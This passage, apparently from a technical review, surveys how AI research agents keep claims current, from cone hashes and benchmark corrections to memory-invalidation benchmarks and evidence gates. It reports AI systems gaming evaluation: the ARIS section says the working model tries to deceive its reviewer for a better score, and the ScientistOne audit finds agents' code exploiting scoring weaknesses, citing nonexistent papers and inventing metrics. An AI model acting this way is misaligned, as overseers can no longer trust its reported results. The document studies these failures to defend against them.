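For each module, the ledger holds the claim that its tests pass. Someone then edits *parse*, which changes H(parse) and therefore H(score) and H(report), but not H(plot). The table compares three ways to choose the hash stored with each claim.

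| Tests pass for | Cone hash | Hash of that module alone | Hash of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| *parse* | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| *score* | Stale | Fresh (wrong) | Stale |
| *report* | Stale | Fresh (wrong) | Stale |
| *plot* | Fresh | Fresh | Stale (unnecessary) |

Hashing each module alone misses two of the three claims that need rechecking. Hashing the whole project catches all three, but it also triggers a rerun of the *plot* tests, which the edit could not have affected.

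The same calculation works before an edit. Editing a module would change its cone hash and those of all modules that depend on it, so an agent could see in advance that changing *parse* will make three claims stale.

#### How many claims need rechecking

Tiwari and colleagues tested the three options on five public software projects, with one claim per module. In each of 100 trials per project, they treated four randomly chosen modules as edited. A hash of the whole project always required rechecking every claim, so the table compares only the other two options.

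| Project | Modules | Claims to recheck: cone | Claims to recheck: module alone | Required rechecks missed by module alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 28% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 68% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 46% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29% |

Cone hashes required rechecking between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, while hashes of single modules missed between 23% and 68% of the necessary rechecks. The savings depend on how the project is organised. FastAPI has hundreds of example modules that use one central package, so a random edit usually affects only an example. Axum has long chains of dependencies, so most edits affect many other modules.

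The last column seems to understate how much single-module hashes miss. It appears to average the percentages from the 100 trials, so a trial that affects four claims counts as much as one that affects 80. Based on the average numbers of claims, single-module hashes missed about 93% of the necessary rechecks in Axum and 73% in FastAPI.

The 7.9% for FastAPI is probably too low for everyday work, because developers do not edit modules at random. The central package was edited most often, with 38 recorded changes in 90 days, and an edit to it affects 177 of the 195 modules, or 91%. Updating the index to find the affected claims took about a tenth of a second after one edit, but rerunning the tests takes longer.

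#### What a code hash cannot detect

The proofs assume that Assay has found all the dependencies. For most programming languages, it finds import statements by matching text patterns, which misses modules that the program chooses at runtime and code that other code generates. If *score* loaded *parse* in one of these ways, an edit to *parse* would leave the claim about *score* fresh.

A hash also doesn't reflect events outside the files it covers. Tiwari and colleagues suggest extending the method to the claim that a project has no known vulnerabilities, using a hash of the file that lists the exact version of each outside library. But a security researcher can find a flaw in a listed version, which makes the claim false without changing the file or its hash. This claim therefore also needs a date or an outside event as an expiry condition.

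A fresh claim can still have poor evidence. If the tests for *parse* never try an empty answer, they will pass whether or not the code handles one. The hash shows only that the code hasn't changed since the tests ran.

Tiwari and colleagues also scripted nine kinds of misuse by a coding agent. Assay blocked all nine, but the same people designed both the misuse and the defences. They have not yet tested whether Assay improves the work of real AI agents.

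### Benchmark corrections as expiry events

Claims about AI systems often depend on a benchmark that somebody else maintains. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The website systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 original problems and removed 12, which matches this percentage.

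Suppose a ledger contains the claim that M solves 40% of FrontierMath, based on a run in April 2026.

| Date | Event | Suitable status |
|---|---|---|
| April | M solves 140 of 350 problems | Supported |
| 11 May | Epoch announces that it has found errors | Suspended until the corrections are out |
| 12 June | Epoch releases the new version | Stale until somebody tests M on it |

A hash of the problem set would not have changed on 11 May, because the errors had been there from the start and the corrected set did not exist yet. Most people couldn't compute the hash anyway, because the problems are unpublished. The most useful expiry condition for this claim is therefore any correction notice from Epoch.

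The old score is also a poor guide to the new one, so somebody has to run the test again. The update left 203 problems unchanged. If M solved 81 of those (40%) in April and its answers to them stay the same, its score on the new version of 338 problems could be anywhere from 24% (81/338) to 64% (216/338), depending on how many of the 135 corrected problems it solves.

The correction might affect other claims based on the same run less. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, the update raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A claim that M does better than model N would still become stale on 11 May but would have a good chance of passing the new check. A claim that M's answers matched the original answer key on 140 problems would not need a new check, since the correction doesn't change what happened in April.

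### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case can go out of date in the same ways. In a dynamic safety case, the developer links the argument's claims to measurements of the running system and keeps updating the argument while the system is in use.

For example, the developer of M might claim that users cannot get M to help with a cyberattack. The claim might depend on the current version of M, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and the assumption that nobody has published a way around the filter. A program can detect a new version of M or of the filter by comparing hashes. If somebody publishes a way around the filter, both hashes stay the same, so the entry needs to list that outside event as a separate expiry condition. The developer could also test the filter every week and mark the claim stale if the filter blocks fewer than 99% of a set of test attacks.

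The 99% threshold is a judgement. If the weekly test contains only old attacks, the filter may keep passing long after users have found new ones. A review date would at least make somebody look at the test set again.

### Setting a review date from data

A team can set a review date from data on how quickly similar claims have gone out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) provides such data for medical systematic reviews, which collect and combine the trials of a treatment. The researchers checked 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 for the first sign that each needed updating, such as new information about harm, a change in whether a main result was statistically significant, or a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect. Half of the reviews went without any such sign for 5.5 years after publication.

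| Time elapsed | Needed updating, counting from publication | Needed updating, counting from the end of the search for trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | Not reported |
| 1 year | 15% | 4% |
| 2 years | 23% | 11% |

A team decides what share of claims it can accept being outdated, then finds the corresponding review date in the table. If it accepts about one in ten, the review date would be roughly two years after the search.

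A claim's expiry period should start from the last search for evidence rather than the day the claim was entered in the ledger. When the reviews were published, 7% of them already needed updating because new evidence had appeared since their searches ended.

Some topics also need earlier dates. At any given time, reviews about heart and circulatory disease were 2.7 times as likely to go out of date as other reviews. If p is the usual risk by a certain time and h is this ratio, the higher risk is:

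1 − (1 − p)ʰ

With a usual one-year risk of 4%, a ratio of 2.7 gives a one-year risk of 1 − 0.96^2.7, or about 10%, for a review on heart disease. Such a review would therefore reach the one-in-ten level after one year instead of two. The estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.36 to 5.34, which puts the one-year risk anywhere from 5% to 20%. Reviews whose original trials had differing results also went out of date faster, with a ratio of 2.15. This suggests giving claims labelled "mixed evidence" an earlier review date than claims labelled "supported".

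The numbers themselves shouldn't be carried over to AI, where models and benchmarks may change several times a year. But a team could build the same kind of table from its own ledger if each entry records the date of the last search and the date a check first found the claim outdated. The calculation should also include claims that have passed every check so far, counted as lasting at least until their latest check. Leaving them out would make claims seem to go out of date faster than they do.

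An expiry date also has little effect if nobody acts on it. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) examined reviews that authors intend to update regularly as new evidence appears. Of the 19 reviews that had a planned update interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the reviews examined carried a notice that its authors had retired it. In a ledger, a program should mark the claim as stale when the date passes, so that readers get a warning even if the author no longer maintains the claim.

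## Finding outdated claims that carry no expiry condition

An expiry condition only catches changes that somebody thought to list. Suppose an AI assistant has stored that a user's commute takes 25 minutes, and the user later mentions unpacking boxes in a new house. The stored time is probably wrong now, but the user didn't mention commuting. This is implicit invalidation, where new information undermines an earlier claim without referring to it.

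The same thing can happen in a research ledger. The claim that a full run of benchmark B takes 40 minutes becomes doubtful once somebody records that the team has moved to different computers. No file hash changes, and the two entries share so few words that a search for contradictions among similar claims would probably miss the conflict. Most tests so far use AI assistants' memories rather than research claims, but the problem has the same form.

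### The STALE benchmark

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a new message makes an earlier belief wrong without any message stating that it is wrong. Half are same-attribute conflicts, where both messages concern one fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. The other half are propagated conflicts, where a change in one fact undermines a different one, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

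Language models drafted the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then hid each pair of messages in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about it, for a total of 1,200 questions.

| Probe | Question about the cyclist | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still commute by bike? | Notices that the injury has changed this |
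| Premise resistance | Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Corrects the assumption |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests something other than cycling |

In the scores below, each cell gives same-attribute conflicts first and propagated conflicts second.

| System | Notices the change | Corrects the premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
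|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

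Gemini-3.1-pro detected 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but when a question was based on the old fact, it corrected the error only 30% of the time. People usually ask the second kind of question, because someone relying on an outdated claim doesn't know it is outdated.

Adding a memory system often didn't help. Zep, which records four timestamps for each fact, scored 6.0%, below the plain model it ran on. LightMem did better, but even when its search returned the new evidence for an everyday request such as the commute plan, 78.6% of answers didn't reflect it. The old memory usually remained alongside the new one. LightMem often found the outdated memory when new evidence came in, but flagged only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update.

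CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that judgement when new information arrives. It checks memories the change might affect, including those on other subjects, and marks each one as kept, stale, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly because the model got better at noticing changes and correcting false premises. GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still scored well below Gemini-3.1-pro without any memory system when tested on acting on the change. A correct "stale" label in a ledger therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will take it into account when planning.

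All 400 scenarios contain a real conflict, so the benchmark can't show how often a system discards a memory that is still valid. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user accustomed to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors, and the benchmark counts this as a move. Someone on holiday in the desert could write the same message. In a ledger, evidence like this should prompt a check of the old claim rather than its retraction.

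### TRACE: propose broadly, then verify

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the shared work. Before the agent sees its old memories again, TRACE selects the ones the agent may still use.

Detecting implicit invalidation takes two steps. A language model first scans later events for any that might undermine a stored memory, and it pairs each memory with even doubtful candidates. A separate call then examines each pair alongside the original messages and decides whether the later event rules out using the memory now. In the test on STALE's 200 propagated conflicts with a Qwen model, the scan proposed 5,610 pairs and the second step accepted 385 (6.9%). Without the second step, the agent would have lost many memories just because they shared a subject with something new. Xiong and colleagues don't report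 how many of the 385 were correct.

In one case, a user who was always asleep by 10:30 p.m. later started an evening shift and took a bus home after midnight. The landlord then offered $100 off the rent if the user locked a gate at exactly 10:15 every night. An agent that retrieved the memories of both the bedtime and the shift could say that the bedtime had changed, but its advice on the offer was about safety in the dark. With TRACE, the agent advised against signing because the user would be at work.

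Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with five simpler policies: restoring all the old memories, starting from nothing, retrieving old and new memories together (called Static), and two existing memory designs.

| Model | TRACE | Best simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 52.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.8% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 54.4% | 26.9% |

These scores are averages over STALE's three probes. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the detection of implicit invalidation, the Qwen score fell from 52.3% to 26.5%, which indicates that this detection accounts for the gain. TRACE had no consistent advantage on Memora, a benchmark where later messages state the changes explicitly.

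The Gemini row also shows how much these scores depend on the test setup. Gemini-3-flash reached 70.3% with the Static policy, while Gemini-3.1-pro averaged only 46% on the same type of conflict in the original benchmark. The two studies used different judges and presented the history to the models differently.

TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per case, compared with about 217,000 for the simpler policies. On a subset of 60 cases, CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% against 58.9%) but used two million tokens per case. TRACE's accuracy on that subset fell from 73% to 43% when the agent left later in the history, probably because agents that left later had more stored memories to check. That would be worrying for large ledgers. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to longer absences, but every agent returned at the same point, so those that left later were away for less time.

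#### False invalidations

Xiong and colleagues do not directly report a rate of false invalidation. The closest figures come from a different test, in which the returning agent has its own earlier answer and a newer one from its teammates, and only one is valid. TRACE withheld the valid answer in 4.0% of cases with Qwen, 1.7% with Gemini and 7.4% with DeepSeek, and let the invalid answer through in at most 1.6%. Those rates are low, but choosing between two answers is much easier than finding one outdated memory among hundreds.

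TRACE also misses some changes. One user preferred familiar places and predictable outings, then began exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. The second step did not confirm that the old preference was outdated, and the agent failed all three probes even though it had retrieved both memories.

### PACMI: pass the change on and keep the old record

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes the links between memories are already recorded. When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI follows the links to everything that depends on it, much as a truth maintenance program would. It gives each memory one of four states and deletes nothing.

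Suppose a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The last two columns show how much each state adds to or subtracts from a memory's score when PACMI searches for memories relevant to a question.

| Memory | Why its state changes | State | Question about now | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Sydney | New evidence replaces it | Superseded | −0.22 | +0.12 |
| The commute takes 25 minutes | The address supported it | Needs verification | +0.04 | +0.04 |
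| The user should leave home at 8:15 | It used the commuting time | Historical only | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| The user is an accountant | No change | Active | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The old address therefore ranks low when somebody asks for a nearby restaurant and high when somebody asks where the user used to live. PACMI also checks whether a question assumes a superseded fact and, if it does, gives the answering model both the old fact and the current one.

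The test had 100 cases, each with six memories and one new piece of evidence. Each case came with a question about the present, one with an outdated premise, and one about the past.

| Method | Present | Outdated premise | Past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Rewrite old memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Version of CUPMem | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
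| Version of A-MEM, which links related notes | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Rewriting memories in place did badly on questions about the past because it erased the answers. After a user's home changed from Berlin to Singapore, the system could no longer retrieve where the user had lived before. This is good evidence for keeping superseded claims in a ledger.

The evidence for passing invalidation along links is weaker. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers with this step and 11 without it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Switching off the premise check had a much larger effect, raising errors on outdated premises from 3 in 100 to 50 in 100. Each case had only six memories, so the answering model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway, and the labels on dependent memories could add little. They might matter more in a large ledger, but Wang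 and colleagues haven't tested one.

PACMI recorded no false invalidations, but none were possible because every linked memory in the benchmark was affected. A user who moves to the next street may keep the same commute. Wrongly labelling a memory "needs verification" would do little harm in that case, but PACMI would also move the 8:15 departure to "historical only" without checking it. PACMI has no rule either for a memory that has other support, which support sets are designed to handle.

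The benchmark's annotations also supplied all the links. In practice, the link between an address and a commuting time tends to be missing. A ledger could combine the two methods by searching for unrecorded dependencies as TRACE does and saving each confirmed one as a link. It would then mark the commuting time automatically the next time the person moves.

### How likely a claim is to be out of date

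TRACE and PACMI both depend on the system receiving information about a change. Often that information doesn't arrive, so someone has to check whether the claims still hold. Checking every claim constantly would take too much time, so a ledger needs a way to select which claims to check.

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, start from how often facts change. Suppose a fact changes at rate λ per step and reverts at rate μ, as when a road closes and reopens. If q is the chance that the recorded value is wrong, then after Δ steps without a check:

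q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) × e^(−(λ + μ)Δ)

q∞ = λ / (λ + μ)

The number q∞ is where the chance settles if nobody ever checks. Take λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.01, and a fact that somebody has just checked, so that q starts at 0. Then q∞ is 0.02/0.03, or about 0.667, and after 30 steps:

q = 0.667 × (1 − e^(−0.9)) = 0.667 × 0.593 ≈ 0.40

If a claim depends on three such facts, each changing independently, the chance that at least one of them is wrong by then would be 78%. For software versions, it is probably more accurate to assume that changes never revert. The chance that a single fact is wrong would then be 45% after 30 steps and would keep rising towards 100%.

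A high chance of being wrong doesn't by itself make a claim worth checking. If an agent is almost sure that a claim is outdated, it can simply stop using it. Let ℓ be the loss from using an outdated item and g the benefit lost by setting aside a good one. The value of a check is then:

min(q × ℓ, (1 − q) × g)

With ℓ and g both set to 10 for illustration, the example gives:

| Steps since the last check | Chance that the fact is wrong | Value of a check |
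|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 46 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 3.7 |

The value of checking a fact peaks at about 46 steps, when the fact is as likely to be wrong as right. ERRAND adjusts this value for how often the agent uses the item and how long the answer will stay useful, then divides it by the resources the check requires. The agent checks only if the result is above a threshold, which rises when the budget is tight. Anything the agent observes while working also updates the probabilities, without a separate check.

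#### What the tests found

Wu and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, for 2,000 steps in a scripted world where paths closed and prices moved without notice. The agent started with 26 stored items, all correct. Without any rechecking, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that used a still-correct item and 6.3% of the steps that used an outdated one.

The table gives success over all the steps where a check could matter, with a limit on checking actions per 100 steps.

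| Policy | Limit of 6 | Limit of 12 | Limit of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rechecking | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Fixed schedule | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Random checks | 55.1% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Check whenever in doubt | 57.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| ERRAND | 65.8% | 71.9% | 71.5% |

The first three ways of allocating the budget gave similar results, so the gain came from choosing the right items to check. Even with no limit on checks, ERRAND used only 11% of its steps for them. The policy of checking whenever in doubt used 71% and still did worse than ERRAND with a limit.

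The advantage is much smaller on steps where the agent used a stored item (57.8% against 56.0% at a limit of 12). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from not using outdated items.

The formula needs reasonable estimates of how fast things change. Replacing them with uncalibrated ones lowered the score by 13 points, more than removing any other part did. In a second scripted world, a schedule based on published half-lives did about as well as ERRAND at first (68.3%), but fell to 46.7% once the real rate of change no longer matched those half-lives.

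Both worlds were artificial, with separate facts that an agent could easily check once it reached them. Rechecking a research claim may mean rerunning an experiment, and few ledgers have enough history to estimate λ. Even with rough guesses, it still seems useful to start with the claims that are in real doubt, are used often, and would have serious consequences if wrong.

### What agents choose to check

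ERRAND uses a formula to choose which checks to run. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) found that language models can choose poorly when they pick the checks themselves and can run only a few.

In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line memories about a business and may look up the source records of two. One memory warns against ever reusing a targeted discount because it hurt customer retention. In half of the cases, that warning has been withdrawn in a newer record, which the agent sees if it looks up the memory's source. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

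Six recent Claude and GPT models were much less likely to check a memory when it contained a warning worded as a firm prohibition. They looked up the warning's source in only 20.1% of 900 runs, compared with 66.9% when Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text.

When the warning was out of date, the agent followed it in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). It went with the newer record in all 32 runs where it had looked up the warning's source, and in 2 of the other 118. Nakayashiki then used one of the two lookups to fetch that source, whatever the agent had asked for, and decisions that matched the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a later test on ten other models, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. This shows how much the same lookup budget could achieve, but the method can't be used in practice because the experimenter already knew which memory was outdated.

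The problem depended on how many lookups the agent had.

| Lookups allowed, out of six memories | Agents that checked the outdated warning | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With three or fewer lookups, picking at random would have been better. A real ledger with hundreds of claims would usually be in that range, since nobody can recheck most of it before each decision.

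Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory didn't clearly help. The estimated effect on checking the warning was −4 points (95% interval −11 to +3). Three of the six memories had newer records, and a date doesn't show which change matters for the decision.

Nakayashiki got much better results by telling the agents, in one sentence, to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options. Three of the six memories did so, and one of those three was outdated. With two lookups, decisions that matched the newer record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. With a single lookup, the agents picked the outdated prohibition 43.7% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three.

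The advice fits ERRAND's reasoning, because an old prohibition on the best available option does a lot of harm if it is wrong. But the scenario favored this advice, since the outdated memory was the one that ruled out the tempting option. If the outdated claim had been an ordinary figure, such as the commuting time, the same advice would have sent the agents to check prohibitions that were still in force.

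## Gates that admit only supported claims

Marking a claim as outdated does not stop an AI agent from relying on it, as the tests by Chao and colleagues showed. A gate is a rule that blocks a claim or action until its ledger entry meets stated conditions, so the decision no longer rests with the agent that writes the text. For claim C1, that model M solves 62% of benchmark B, a simple set of rules might look like this:

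| State of the entry | What the system may write |
|---|---|
| Supported, no open conflict | The full claim: "M solves 62% of B" |
| Mixed evidence | A weaker claim: "M solved 62% of B in one evaluation and 55% in another" |
| Missing evidence | Nothing, until somebody supplies evidence |
| Stale | Nothing, until somebody repeats the evaluation |

The evidence for C1 is mixed, so only the weaker sentence could go into the report. That sentence is a new claim and needs its own entry, with the two evaluation logs as support. Assay gates code merges, and the Transactional Research Ledger gates manuscript exports. The five systems below apply their checks while an AI agent is still doing the research and writing the paper.

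### ResearchLoop: one claim from blocked to admitted

ResearchLoop, which Xia and Wang released in May 2026, keeps its ledger and gates as text files alongside the project's code. An agent adds evidence, and a script decides whether a claim's status changes. The entry for one of the project's own claims contains roughly the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C_EFF_001 |
| Research question | The question that the work was meant to answer |
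| Claim class | Empirical |
| Statement | ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims |
| Required evidence | Records of controlled runs, fixed baselines, metrics and audit labels, with the name of the gate that checks them |
| Status | Admitted |
| Scope | Evaluation section, for the results of an automatic audit only |
| Audit note | The reason for the decision |

The claim class determines what evidence the claim needs.

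| Class | Evidence | What the evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A specification, gate file or ledger entry | What the protocol requires |
| Process | Run reports, file hashes, notes from the end of a version | What happened in this project |
| Audit | A scoring guide fixed in advance, or a record of human decisions | The label under that guide |
| Empirical | Controlled runs, baselines, metrics and an audit | An effect, within the limits of what the runs tested |

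Quick tests that only show the software runs cannot support any result. The classes separate claims that are easy to confuse in a draft. For example, a specification is enough to show that ResearchLoop records file hashes, but it would take an experiment to show that the hashes make research more reproducible.

The claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims took several versions of the project to get through.

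| Version | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | No controlled runs | Blocked |
| V2 | A pilot on coding exercises, which the team judged unlike real research | Blocked |
| V5 | Six tasks, with a trend in the right direction but no significant difference | Usable as description only |
| V7 | 16 tasks, each run three times per condition | Admitted for the automatic audit |

In the 16-task study, agents wrote analysis reports from supplied data files. The reported differences imply that about 13% of claims were unsupported with an ordinary prompt and about 5% with ResearchLoop. The difference was borderline significant in a task-by-task comparison (p = 0.081).

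The script that labelled the claims counted one as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or computation in the supplied material, without checking whether that material supported the claim. ResearchLoop instructs its agents to link claims to evidence, so part of the improvement may come from their citing more files. Xia and Wang acknowledge that a claim with a complete trail can still be scientifically weak, which is why they admitted the claim about this improvement only for the automatic audit.

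The gate is weaker still, because the version printed in the report checks only that three files exist: a record of the runs, a list of baselines and the audit labels. It would pass even if the labels showed that ResearchLoop had made things worse. ResearchLoop's gates can also match a file's content or its hash, so this one could have required the labels to show a reduction of a stated size. As printed, it establishes only that somebody did the study, and people have to read the result themselves.

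The ledger also contains two results that are hard to reconcile. In V6, 225 runs showed no effect of the evidence gate on claim quality, and the ledger blocked the claim that the gate improved it. In the later study, removing the gate raised the share of unsupported claims by 5.4 percentage points, and the ledger admitted a claim that the gate helps. Xia and Wang do not explain the difference. They fixed a scoring error in V7, but the error had made runs without the gate look worse, so fixing it should have made the gate's benefit look smaller. The ledger does at least keep the V6 result on file, which an ordinary paper could have left out.

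### How ARIS carries a failed audit forward

A check that files exist cannot distinguish a sound experiment from a flawed one. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026), a set of tools for automated machine-learning research, uses language models to tell the difference. One model does the work and another reviews it. Three audits connect the experiments to the final paper.

| Audit | What it looks for | Result |
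|---|---|---|
| Experiment integrity | Answer keys written by a model, scores scaled by the model's own output, numbers missing from the result files, metrics that never ran, conclusions broader than the tests | A status such as "warning" or "fail" |
| Result to claim | Whether the results establish each claim | "Supported", "partially supported" or "invalidated", recorded in a claim ledger |
| Manuscript | Wrong numbers, reporting only the best run, settings that differ from the experiment, arithmetic errors, overclaiming | A label such as "exact match", "number mismatch" or "missing evidence" |

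Suppose benchmark B had no official answers, and the evaluation script used another model's answers as the key. The log and the manuscript both give 62%, so a check that compares them would find an exact match. But the score only measures how often M agrees with the other model. The integrity audit should detect that the key came from a model and record a failure. C1 then cannot be labeled "supported" in the ledger until somebody fixes the problem.

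This protection has two gaps. A failed integrity audit does not stop the run, and the failure limits later verdicts only if the audit's report exists. Users can run each audit separately, so someone who skips the integrity audit could get a "supported" verdict without warning. Treating a missing report as a failed audit would be safer. The rule also allows "partially supported" after a failure, which seems too generous for a score based on the wrong answers.

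ARIS tries to keep the reviewer independent by giving it file locations and a goal rather than the working model's summary, and by starting the manuscript audit in a new conversation with no history. Yang and colleagues say they need strict audits because the working model tries to deceive the reviewer in various ways to get a better score.

They have not tested the audits in a controlled study. They describe one overnight run of about eight hours, in which the system went through four rounds of review, ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that lacked support. The reviewer's score for the paper rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10, but nobody counted how many of the remaining claims had support.

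### ScientistOne: an evidence chain for each type of claim

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, set out what a research paper needs to be verifiable. They distinguish four types of claim and require a different chain of evidence for each. They also built a system that follows these requirements and an audit that can be applied to papers from any system.

| Claim type | Required chain | What the audit tests |
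|---|---|---|
| Citation ("Smith showed X") | The cited work exists and its content fits the description | Whether the work exists |
| Numerical ("M scores 62%") | The number leads to a recorded output | Whether rerunning the code gives the paper's main score |
| Methodological ("we use a three-layer network") | The description leads to the code that implements it | Whether the method section describes the submitted code |
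| Conclusion ("M beats N by 5%") | The conclusion follows from other supported claims | Nothing directly |

A fourth check in the audit covers the code rather than a type of claim. It looks for solutions that break the task's rules, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program.

ScientistOne attaches evidence before it writes the paper. A language model drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score file, citation or other record. A program checks that those records exist and that the main score is right, while a model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system then drops or softens the claims that fail. If too few claims have support after this, it stops without producing a paper. After the full text is written, a component called the Claim Verifier checks each claim again, and a model rewrites or removes those that fail.

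In 15 of ScientistOne's papers, the verifier matched 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) to the log lines they cited. It allows a difference of 5%, so a paper could report 62% where the log has 60%. It also misses exaggeration that contains no number. Meng and colleagues report that some papers described their results in terms such as "near-optimal" without enough evidence. The last step removes the tags from the text, so readers of the finished paper do not see which record each claim came from.

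#### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems research, such as assigning AI models to processors and scheduling database transactions. All five systems used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Main score reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that do not exist | Method section fits the code |
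|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

(The score column leaves out one problem, because its scores depend on the speed of the computer.)

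Many of the failures would be hard to notice by reading the paper. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had invented its own metric and used it consistently, so the text made sense. Another paper reported nearly the right score but described an algorithm that was nowhere in the code. In four of AI-Scientist-v2's seven failures, the writing model took a score from another stage of the search instead of the submitted code's score.

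The results favour ScientistOne for reasons that have little to do with the systems' general quality. Its developers designed it to meet the standard that the audit measures, and they adapted the other systems to these problems themselves. They attribute most of AI-Scientist-v2's rule-breaking to a poor fit between its design and the tasks, and they advise leaving that system out of comparisons on rule-breaking and on whether the method matches the code.

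The perfect result on references also covers only citations to papers that do not exist, which are the rarer kind of citation error. Jeong's audit found far more citations to real papers that did not support the claim. ScientistOne uses a language model to check whether a cited paper's abstract supports the claim, but the audit doesn't measure how well that works.

### EviGraph: supported claims and matching numbers

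EviGraph organises a research project as a graph that runs from a problem and a gap in earlier work through a hypothesis, an experiment and a finding to a claim. It sends faulty work back before any writing starts. In one run, a hypothesis about attention patterns in a language model was linked to a gap about overcomplicated classifiers. The experiment ran successfully, but the hypothesis did not address the gap. EviGraph regenerated the hypothesis and then, in order, the experiment, finding and claim that depended on it. If a repair increases the number of faults or breaks a valid chain, EviGraph returns to an earlier version.

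Writing can begin only when every claim kept in the graph has a valid chain of evidence. A paper with no claims would meet this condition, so the gate also requires at least one claim and all the results specified in the task. If the budget runs out first, the system returns "Incomplete" instead of a paper.

*EviGraph* reports two measures over 45 research tasks from two benchmarks:

Claim support rate = claims traceably supported by the research run ÷ all claims extracted from the paper

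Experimental data consistency = reported values that match the run's records ÷ all reported experimental values

A language model extracts the claims and values and determines which count as supported or matching. All three systems used the same underlying model.

| System | Claim support rate | Experimental data consistency |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
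| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

NanoResearch had the most accurate numbers but the lowest share of supported claims, because a system can copy every number correctly and still draw conclusions that the numbers don't justify. EviGraph did better on claims than either rival, but about one in eight of its reported values did not match the records, compared with one in 26 for NanoResearch. The paper reports a 40% gain in claim support, which is the relative increase from 27% to 37.85%, or about 11 percentage points.

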